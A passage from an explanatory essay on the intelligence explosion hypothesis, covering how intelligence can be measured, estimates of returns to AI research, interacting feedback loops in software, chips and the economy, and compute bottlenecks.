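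A talk abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, makes a similar concession. It calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but considers rapid, safety-relevant change credible.

The third row of the table shows why the distinction matters. A series of machines that levels off at 26 times the human level never reaches Chalmers's superintelligence, so Thorstad would be right about the strong hypothesis. But if those machines arrived within two years, governments would have very little time to adapt, even if growth had begun to slow.

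Thorstad says that people who drop the strong hypothesis for a weaker one still have to explain how the danger arises. They can't assume that one system will gain control of the world, because slower growth gives competitors time to catch up and people time to respond. They also can't assume that the system would have almost unlimited abilities, so they need to show how more ordinary abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, could lead to a catastrophe as large as human extinction. If the threat is decades away, later generations may be better placed to deal with it, since they will know more about the technology.

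A short burst of progress in the near future would reduce the first and third of these difficulties, which depend mostly on speed, but the second would remain. How much harm machines could do at 5 or 26 times the human level depends on what they need besides intelligence, and neither Chalmers's premises nor Bostrom's equation includes that.

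## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can grow

The claim that a machine is at 26 times the human level requires a scale on which people and machines both have scores, and on which the ratio of two scores means something. Chalmers assumed that such a scale exists. Pigliucci objected on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that without a quantitative measure nobody could tell AI from AI+ (a machine more intelligent than any human) or AI++ (superintelligence). His objection holds for AI++, because recognising it requires knowing how far apart minds are in intelligence, but we can recognise AI+ just by ranking minds in order.

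Ord distinguishes two problems with measuring intelligence. People disagree about which abilities make up intelligence, and even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranking. He thinks far fewer people have noticed the second problem.

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness but doesn't measure how much harder one is than another. It puts corundum at 9 and diamond at 10 because diamond scratches corundum, but in direct measurements diamond is about four times as hard. IQ scores also come from a ranking. Test-makers set the average at 100 and convert a person's place in the population into a score. An IQ of 195 already corresponds to about one person in eight billion, so an IQ of 10,000 has no meaning on this scale.

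### Skills or the ability to learn them

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two old ideas of what intelligence is. The first is that intelligence is a collection of skills. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took this view in 1968 when he defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The second, which Chollet prefers, is that intelligence is the ability to learn tasks that nobody prepared you for.

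His reason is that designers can give a program skill by supplying a great deal of knowledge or practice. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program may play well only because of what its makers supplied, in which case its skill is poor evidence of how it would cope with anything new.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, each task contributes this amount to a system's score:

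skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the simplest method that works in training needs a lot of changes to work in the test. Chollet weights each task by how much we value it and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

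Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.4 units of experience and the second needs 1.0. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the first and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 for the second. The second system is therefore half as intelligent as the first on this task, although a test of their final skill would show no difference.

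These are real ratios, but nobody can calculate them exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general method exists for finding that program. The values of the tasks are also subjective. He chose to measure human-like intelligence, and he doesn't present his definition as the "one true" definition.

As a practical substitute, he created the ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few examples of how a grid changes, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. AI models score close to the maximum on the first version, but developers can train for a test of learning as they do for other tasks. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models can reuse the rules they infer on closely related problems, or can only produce the one grid the puzzle requires.

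*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats Chollet's definition sympathetically but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. For Good's argument, it matters more that designing machines is a skill. A machine that designs a better successor has the same effect on the world even if it needed a million times more training than a human engineer. Learning efficiency matters to the argument when no training data exist, as is often the case in research.

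On Chollet's view, intelligence also has an upper limit, because it is a conversion ratio. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, since a nearly perfect ball can hardly improve. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single number like height, but thinks the rest of the post is mostly wrong. A limit on efficiency doesn't limit skill to the same degree. A car whose engine wastes no fuel will still go further on a bigger tank, and a perfectly efficient learner could likewise keep gaining skills from more experience.

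Under another definition of intelligence, an explosion looks doubtful. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) considers machines that know mathematical truths, and assumes that a designer would know its creation's code and know that the creation's mathematical beliefs are true. Under these assumptions, the designer could work out whatever the creation knows, so no single machine can design one more intelligent than itself, though designers who collaborate might. The result applies to what a machine could deduce with unlimited time. When time is limited, a creation can still outperform its designer, as a chess engine beats programmers who could in principle work out its moves by hand.

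### A society that only runs faster

Chalmers doesn't count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter examined the difference in a reply to him, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world whose computers keep getting faster.

If the computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up. For a while they can record what happens and study it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Eventually their instruments can't keep up, and Hutter suspects that the society would then look like noise, partly because well-compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

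Hutter's answer depends on how the extra computing power is used. If it speeds up only the minds, they have more time to think between events and should make better decisions. But they also receive less new information per hour of thought, so the gain may have a limit. If the extra power is used to add more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many people make a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

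In the uniform case, nobody in the society has become more intelligent in any ordinary sense. But if people outside sent it a problem, the society, running at 1,000 times human speed, would return a century's work in about five weeks, provided the work needed no experiments in the slower outside world. That could transform human history even if no mind exceeded the human level. A speed explosion, in which faster computers do the research that makes computers faster still, therefore deserves attention for its consequences, but it isn't evidence that minds far beyond ours are possible.

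### Elo points and odds

There is no dispute in chess about which abilities count, because everyone agrees that the better player is the one who wins more, but skill can still be measured on different scales. Elo points are a logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, and so roughly exponentially in strength.

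The table shows a program that gains 100 Elo points a year on an opponent who never improves. In the last column, a draw counts as half a win.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is steady in the second column, explosive in the third, and almost flat in the fourth, although all three describe the same games. Whether chess AI seems to be improving exponentially or hitting diminishing returns therefore depends mostly on which column one looks at.

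The same choice affects Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In his chain of machines, each is 10 per cent better than the last, and the 49th is more than 100 times as good as a human. If "good" means strength in the chess sense and the human has 2,000 Elo points, each machine gains about 17 points on its predecessor, and the 49th has about 2,800, or 40 per cent more than the human. The percentage gain in points shrinks at every step, and the chain would need about 12,000 generations to reach 200,000 points, 100 times the human's rating. A critic could therefore describe the same machines as a case of diminishing returns.

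Chalmers concedes that any measure on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled so that the argument fails. He replies that the measure must fit our intuitions well enough for the conclusion to describe something we would recognise as superintelligence. This rules out perverse scales, but intuition gives little help in choosing between reasonable ones. For example, few people have a firm opinion on whether a grandmaster is twice or fifty times as good as a club player.

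His version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a capacity G, such as programming ability, avoids the first problem, deciding which abilities make up intelligence. But his formal definition still compares ratios of G, so someone still has to choose a numerical scale for G. His critics face this difficulty too. Thorstad objects to the claim that intelligence will grow through many orders of magnitude, but the number of orders of magnitude between two machines also depends on the scale.

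One way to define a scale for intelligence is to rate a system by how many average researchers it would take to match its output. This scale has a true zero, and twice the score means twice the workforce. But it can't rate discoveries that no number of average researchers would make, and these matter most to people who expect minds of a different kind.

### Infinity on one scale and 100 per cent on another

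Some facts about growth remain true when the scale of measurement changes. For example, the hyperbola in the first table reaches infinity in year 4. If we replace its value with the number of doublings so far, the new value is 1 in year 2, 2 in year 3, 3 in year 3.5 and 4 in year 3.75. Growth now looks much slower, but the new value still passes every number before the end of year 4. Ord shows more generally that if each of two measures grows without limit whenever the other does, growth is singular on both or on neither.

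Whether growth is super-exponential, however, depends on the scale used to measure it. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year goes 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Its logarithm to base 2 goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is exponential growth. Taking the logarithm again gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is linear growth.

Ord's result means that a theorist asking whether a model reaches infinity needn't choose between a measure and its logarithm. It is less useful for interpreting data, because no finite set of measurements can establish that a quantity will reach infinity. We can observe whether the growth rate rises or falls over some years, but the answer depends on the scale.

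The result also fails when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. Ord's example is a system's mean time between failures. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right, and its error rate falls linearly to zero over four years. It gets 95 per cent right after two years and 97.5 per cent after three. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 to 40, reaches 80 six months later, and is infinite at the end of year 4. This is the earlier hyperbola multiplied by ten, though the system has only eliminated its last few errors.

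Ord calls this a coordinate singularity. Physicists use the term for an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates, like the one at the edge of a black hole in its first mathematical description. Hutter had given a similar example in 2012. If a chess program's skill rises steadily towards perfect play, which scores 1, then 1/(1 − skill) goes to infinity. He doubted that anyone should call this an explosion.

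Hutter also uses a general measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1. It averages a system's performance over every possible environment, giving simpler environments more weight. At face value, the maximum rules out an explosion. Hutter doesn't rely much on this argument, because a tiny advantage near the top might decide who controls the world's resources, and because nobody knows where people are on the scale. If we are near the bottom, intelligence could still grow enough to look like an explosion to us.

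The argument for rapid growth can hold even if the measure of intelligence has a fixed maximum, and a measure without one can give unlimited scores to trivial systems. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) measures intelligence by dividing the logarithm of the number of a system's independent outputs by the length of its description. A short program that multiplies numbers of any size has a fixed length and endlessly many outputs, so its ratio rises without limit as we count more of them.

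### What a time horizon measures

One of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress is the time horizon, published by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Hours have a true zero, so one system's horizon can meaningfully be twice another's, but this doesn't make the first system twice as intelligent.

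Ord points out that the horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. Suppose for simplicity that a system fails at a constant rate per hour of human work. With a one-hour horizon, it would complete an eight-hour task 0.4 per cent of the time. That would rise to 50 per cent with an eight-hour horizon, 92 per cent with a 64-hour horizon and 99 per cent with a 512-hour horizon. Each step multiplies the horizon by eight, but someone who only needs eight-hour tasks done would see two large improvements followed by a small one.

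METR's tasks are mostly routine professional work on a computer. A system with an infinite horizon could do work of that kind perfectly for any length of time. According to Ord, it might still be worse than a person at learning continually, learning from few examples or creative work, and another system might solve far harder problems with much less computation. METR also has the practical difficulty that its longest tasks take a person only 16 hours, but even with longer tasks, the horizon would measure only this kind of work.

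A horizon that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially when measured in hours, which helps an employer judge what work a system can take over. To use this growth as evidence for an intelligence explosion, one has to show that longer horizons on these tasks make systems better at AI research, and by how much.

### Measuring efficiency instead

Many recent models avoid the problem by using algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation is needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring it by the computation needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that computation by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Redefining intelligence would not change this factor, because computation has natural units.

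Their basic model also shows that whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates doesn't depend on how we score intelligence. More efficient algorithms raise capability, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Whether efficiency accelerates depends on the strength of this loop, which is the product of two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Suppose 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 1.2 per cent. The product is 0.6. If we instead measure capability by the square of the old score, the first elasticity doubles to 1 and the second halves to 0.6, so the product is still 0.6.

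Researchers still need some score to estimate the two steps separately. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, though they consider both it and METR's horizon flawed. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without more outside inputs if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Stating the threshold per point is sensible because the index has no true zero, so "1 per cent more capability" would mean little. If Epoch made its points half as large, the equivalent threshold would be about 7 per cent.

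Ord observes that when Tom Davidson and his co-authors use the growing quantity to represent efficiency, they model a "labour explosion", in which the same hardware runs more and more AI researchers of a given quality, rather than growth in intelligence. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so where that brought larger gains.

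The bound helps support the weaker singularity hypotheses, because a vast number of competent researchers could produce rapid and dangerous change, but it doesn't establish the stronger ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could accelerate without capability doing so, for instance if capability had a hard ceiling. Ord adds that even with unlimited computation, current methods might not succeed where answers can't be checked easily and reliably. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose solutions a computer can verify, and there is no such test for a judge's sense of fairness or a historian's explanation of a war.

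## Returns to research: when improvement outpaces rising difficulty

If we measure AI progress by efficiency, the case for an explosion depends on how much research each further gain requires, and the record of human research looks discouraging. In a 2020 paper, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the productivity of research multiplied by the number of researchers. In almost every area they studied, research productivity was falling, and progress continued only because the number of researchers kept rising. Thorstad's figure for chips, an eighteenfold rise in research effort, comes from their work. In their data for the whole American economy, research effort grew by about 5 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, or nearly thirtyfold. The economy's productivity, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital, rose only about two and a half times.

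But these figures describe research done by people. Better chips didn't produce more engineers, so companies had to hire them. Better AI software would let the same computers run more AI systems that do research, and these could improve the software again. Progress would accelerate if the growth of this workforce outpaced the rising difficulty.

### Yudkowsky's question

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He made his earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction quantitative by using k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

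If k is low for intelligence, self-improvement would soon stall. For example, if an AI system's performance is the base-2 logarithm of the work invested in it, 1,024 units of work give a performance of 10. If the system then contributes 10 units of its own work, the total rises to 1,034 but performance rises only to 10.014, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the world economy. If k is well above 1, one system might improve itself so fast that it far surpassed everyone else.

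Yudkowsky cites the pace of hominid evolution as evidence for a high k. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although one would expect it to if each gain required exponentially more work. He also thinks human history is a poor guide to what machines could do, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

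He admits that the comparison of hominids is heavily simplified. Time is an imperfect measure of how much work evolution did, since selection for intelligence may have become stronger once our ancestors had language and tools. Problems that were easy for evolution may also be hard for engineers, or the reverse. The hominid record therefore gives a reason to doubt the logarithmic fizzle, but not a value of k for AI research. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns it expected, so that history could prove some of them wrong.

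### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Economists already had a suitable curve. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed it in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating one another's work and having to coordinate. If λ = 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast. The exponent β accounts for rising difficulty. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves by the time the technology is four times as good.

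These exponents are elasticities. The elasticity of an output Y with respect to an input X is (∂Y/∂X)(X/Y), the slope of Y against X when both axes are logarithmic. In Jones's equation, 1 per cent more researchers produce λ per cent more progress, and 1 per cent better technology changes progress by (1 − β) per cent.

For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then brings λ/β doublings of the technology, and this ratio is called the returns to research. In the American data, productivity grew 1.41 per cent a year and research effort 5.15 per cent, so the returns were about 0.27. Doubling productivity took almost four doublings of research. For chips, the same method gives returns of about five, because density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings.

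To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of the software and C the stock of computing power. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of a given ability. If AI systems do all the research, labour is therefore L = CA. As Ord shows, substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Efficiency now both makes the next discovery harder or easier, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and adds researchers, with an elasticity of λ. These elasticities add up to 1 + λ − β. With C fixed, growth accelerates when this sum is above 1, which means that λ is greater than β and the returns λ/β exceed 1. Ray Solomonoff made a similar substitution in 1985, and Hans Moravec did so later, for AI systems that speed up hardware improvement.

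The table shows three cases. In each, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and all later growth comes from AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (λ/β) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Length of first doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Length of fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
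| Length of tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

Research gets harder in every column. In the first column, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and software efficiency would reach infinity after 46 months if nothing changed. In the last column, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in ten years.

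Authors use the letter r for two quantities. In Ord's paper, r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the first column. In most work on estimating returns, r is the ratio λ/β, which is 1.5 in the same column. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but an r of 1.5 implies much faster acceleration if r is Ord's exponent than if it is the ratio.

The ratio alone also doesn't determine how sharply growth accelerates, which depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.04, the returns would still be 1.5, but ten doublings would take 56 months, hardly less than at a steady pace. A forecaster who knows only the ratio has to assume a value for λ to get a speed, and many assume λ = 1, the most favourable value. In the first column, keeping the returns at 1.5 but setting λ to 1 would shorten the ten doublings from 35 months to 26.

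Returns in different fields are hard to compare because, like growth in intelligence, they depend on the scale used. Squaring the measure of chip density, for example, would double the returns. The model fixes the scale for AI research, because A has to be proportional to the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. We therefore can't infer from the low figure for the American economy or the high one for chips whether AI research would fizzle or explode. For that, we need the returns to research on software efficiency itself.

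### Estimates from software

The most careful attempt to measure these returns is *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the institute Epoch AI. It covers five kinds of software. For four of them, the paper has only a rough figure for how fast efficiency improved, and it measures research effort by counting the different authors who published on the subject.

The simplest way to estimate returns to research is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months and the number of authors, a measure of effort, doubled roughly every 13, so the ratio is about 1.45. To measure uncertainty as well, Erdil and his co-authors started from a very wide range of possible returns, centred on 1, and used the data to narrow it.

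| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

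All the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and this result has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues derived its doubling time by combining a two-year doubling time for hardware with a one-sentence claim in another paper's abstract that progress in algorithms had at least matched progress in hardware.

Author counts are also a doubtful measure of effort, because many people who publish on computer vision have little influence on the best systems. If the effort that mattered had doubled every 9 months instead of every 13, the returns in vision would have been 1, and if it had doubled every 6 months, they would have been 0.67. A small group at the frontier of a new field can easily grow this much faster than the whole field. The data don't show which group to count, because a single figure for progress fits almost any measure of effort.

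Chess is the one field with detailed records. The free program Stockfish has 255 usable measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. Doubling its computing power adds about 99 Elo points, so gains in its rating can be converted into gains in efficiency. Effort is measured by the number of test games its developers ran each day. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which puts the returns at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. On these figures, progress would probably slow down if Stockfish did its own development, though returns slightly above 1 are not ruled out.

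The simple ratio for chess is 2.4, which is almost three times the careful estimate and falls on the other side of the threshold. It is misleading because the method works best when effort and efficiency both grow at constant rates, and growth in Stockfish was not steady. The simple ratios in the table may have similar errors, but those fields have too little data to check.

Even the chess figure has problems. People may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, so progress may cause effort as well as result from it. The figure also measures effort by the number of test games, which are experiments that use computing power, while the AI version of Jones's equation measures effort by the number of researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of experiments they can run.

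Erdil and colleagues also re-examined the American data of Bloom and his co-authors, and their result weakens the case for rising difficulty. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent years would. Erdil's team could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that effort as Bloom measured it had no effect on productivity. Most people will assume that λ is positive, because it would be strange if research had no effect, but the low returns then follow partly from that assumption.

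More recent figures for language models are close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues count both computing power and staff as research effort, and estimate that each was growing about threefold a year at the leading companies. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, so the returns are about 1. This result is also fragile, because other published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times for everything that goes into a finished system. If effort still tripled each year, the returns would be 0.37 and 2.1 respectively.

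### Whether copies count as researchers

In the model so far, doubling efficiency doubles research labour. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson relax this assumption in the growth model of *Rebooting the Singularity*, where the number of effective researchers is proportional to (computing × efficiency)^γ. This replaces λ with γλ in Jones's equation, so growth accelerates when γλ/β is above 1. They think γ is about 1. If it were 0.7, software research with returns of 1.45 would be almost exactly at the threshold.

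A critic of the paper objected that AI systems don't behave this way. A language model's accuracy tends to rise by a fixed amount each time its computation is multiplied by a given factor, so giving it twice as long to think doesn't make its answers twice as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that extra copies would take on different tasks, as extra employees do, rather than all work on the same question. This is a good reply while there are plenty of separate tasks worth doing. It is less convincing for choosing what to try next, because copies of one model would share its blind spots.

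The objection is also partly about λ. Past values of λ reflect how much human researchers, who differ in training and interests, duplicated one another's work. Identical copies might duplicate each other's work more often, or less often if they coordinated perfectly, and we can't tell which from historical data on human research.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use the simple ratios for the four fields in the table, all of which exceed 1, to show that the condition could hold. Kirk-Giannini explained that he trusted these ratios more than the central estimates because they depend less on the choice of statistical model. This preference is reasonable when the data are so sparse, but the chess result shows how much it can matter. Their argument makes the strong singularity hypothesis a serious possibility, but better measurements would be needed to show that it is likely.

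### From returns to a forecast

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate the returns that AI researchers would face from these historical figures. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate through better software alone, with the amount of hardware fixed. They start from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision and make three adjustments.

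Two of these raise the figure. The vision data cover the computation needed to train a system and leave out later improvements, such as better prompting or tool use. Eth and Davidson think including these could raise the returns by up to a factor of two. They allow another factor of up to two for new abilities that no measure of efficiency captures. This gives a range of about 1 to 4.

The third adjustment lowers the estimate. Past researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to their efforts may have come from larger experiments. With hardware fixed, this source of progress would disappear, so Eth and Davidson cut their range to about 0.5 to 2.

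Each adjustment is sensible, but all are guesses, and together they affect the result more than the measurement they start from. The final range includes the threshold. The two authors also point out that the vision data measure the compute used to train a system, while the model needs the compute used to run one. For language models, training and running compute have fallen at broadly similar rates, so this may not change the answer much.

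Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated the returns at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to include both fading progress and an explosion. Suppose that λ = 1, that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and that the returns stay constant. At 0.4, efficiency rises eightfold in the first year and then grows much more slowly. At 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine months, and at 3.6 it does so after two and a half months.

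The returns must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Davidson and Houlden took this into account in simulations that also varied the initial speed-up and the distance to that limit. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These probabilities depend on the judgements used to estimate the returns, so they are best read as a summary of what two well-informed people believe.

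Progress could be fast even if returns to research are low. Replacing a limited number of human researchers with perhaps millions of AI systems would cause a single large jump in speed before any feedback began. Forethought suggests that the doubling time for efficiency might drop from six months to one or two. If the returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, each later doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. This supports the weak singularity hypothesis even if the strong one is false. However, the result depends on the size of the initial jump, which the returns to research don't determine.

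### Chips, factories and money

Assuming a fixed stock of hardware helps isolate the effect of software, but companies will probably keep making chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI systems could write better software, design better chips, or control the robots that build and run chip factories. In the paper's terms, a software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three.

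Chip design has a much better record than software. In the past, each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. Part of that came from factories and equipment, so the returns to thinking alone must be lower, but they could fall a long way and still exceed 1. Chip production could have constant returns even without new ideas if robots can build everything that goes into a robot and its factory, because twice as many robots could then build twice as many more. Small improvements in design would then be enough for acceleration. Scarce materials could lower these returns, though new technology has usually made up for scarcity in the past.

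Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The ranking is more credible than the numbers, because each added loop removes a reason for growth to stall. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start, since people can change a program in minutes but take years to build a chip factory.

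The type of explosion would affect who controlled the results. A software explosion could happen inside one American company that already owned enough chips. An AI-technology explosion would also involve firms in countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. A full-stack explosion would favour countries with a large industrial base, including China. If only a full-stack explosion is likely, then a sudden takeover by a single laboratory is less likely.

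Two feedback loops can accelerate together even if each would slow down on its own. In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when this happens in a general model of technologies that improve one another. Their condition, which Cunningham and colleagues explain, uses a table of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage rise in one technology's rate of improvement when that technology or another gets 1 per cent better. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the whole system responds when its parts grow together in the right proportions.

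Suppose software and chips each have an elasticity of 0.8 with respect to themselves, so that growth in either alone would slow down. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in one raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.3 per cent. If both get 1 per cent better, each improves 1.1 per cent faster, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and growth accelerates. With cross-effects of 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.9 and growth slows. Acceleration also requires the effect to run both ways. If better chips sped up software research but better software did nothing for chips, the eigenvalue would remain 0.8 however much software benefited.

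In the network model, the effects of fields on one another matter as much as the returns within each field, but economists have measured these cross-effects far less well. Both sides of the debate often neglect them. Critics show that one loop has returns below 1 and conclude that no explosion is possible, while advocates add up promising loops without asking whether they reinforce one another.

Another loop can run through the economy, where more capable AI produces more output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, progress accelerates if the contributions of the software loop and the economic loops sum to more than 1. A software loop worth 0.7 would be enough if the economic loops contributed 0.4.

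To check whether improvement outpaces rising difficulty, economists would need to know several elasticities, including how strongly output responds to better AI. So far that response looks weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The feedback loop is easier to see within a single AI company, where better models bring in customers, whose payments help buy more chips. But much of the money for chips still comes from investors, who are paying for what they expect AI to earn later.

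## Bottlenecks and ceilings

AI systems would directly increase only the thinking that goes into research, which also needs experiments, equipment and data. Suppose a research team spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. Thinking and experiments are complementary inputs here, because more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other. A bottleneck is an input, such as experiments in this example, that limits progress however plentiful the other inputs become.

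Most inputs can partly replace one another. For example, a team with more time to think can plan its experiments better and run fewer of them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets a maximum speed. The table shows how much faster AI research would go if thinking increased but the stock of computers didn't, assuming that thinking and computing matter equally today. The figures for unlimited thinking are from Davidson (2025), *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

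| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the thinking | Speed with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |

The first row describes the team that waits half the time. The third and fourth rows also contain a bottleneck, but research could still become ten or twenty times faster before the bottleneck mattered much. So a critic has to show both that a bottleneck exists and that it would keep the speedup small.

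### Seven possible limits

In 2011 Anders Sandberg asked an email list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) answers all seven. The essay, which became a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, assumes that somebody has already built a human-level AI capable of understanding its own design.

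They expected money to stop being a problem once such a system worked, because companies would want the profits and governments would race one another. This answer has held up very well, since investors began to put large sums into AI long before any system met the two men's description.

Their answer on software has held up less well. They wrote that if the software proved too complicated to improve, the AI could instead look for hardware with a clock speed a thousand times higher. But clock speeds had almost stopped rising by the mid-2000s, and chips have since improved mainly by doing more operations at once. The worry that software would be too complicated for an AI to improve has also faded, since programming is now one of the things AI systems do best.

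They thought that if the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, few copies could exist and the explosion would start slowly. They didn't foresee how much more hardware it would take to train a leading model than to run it. A company with enough hardware to train one can therefore also run many copies.

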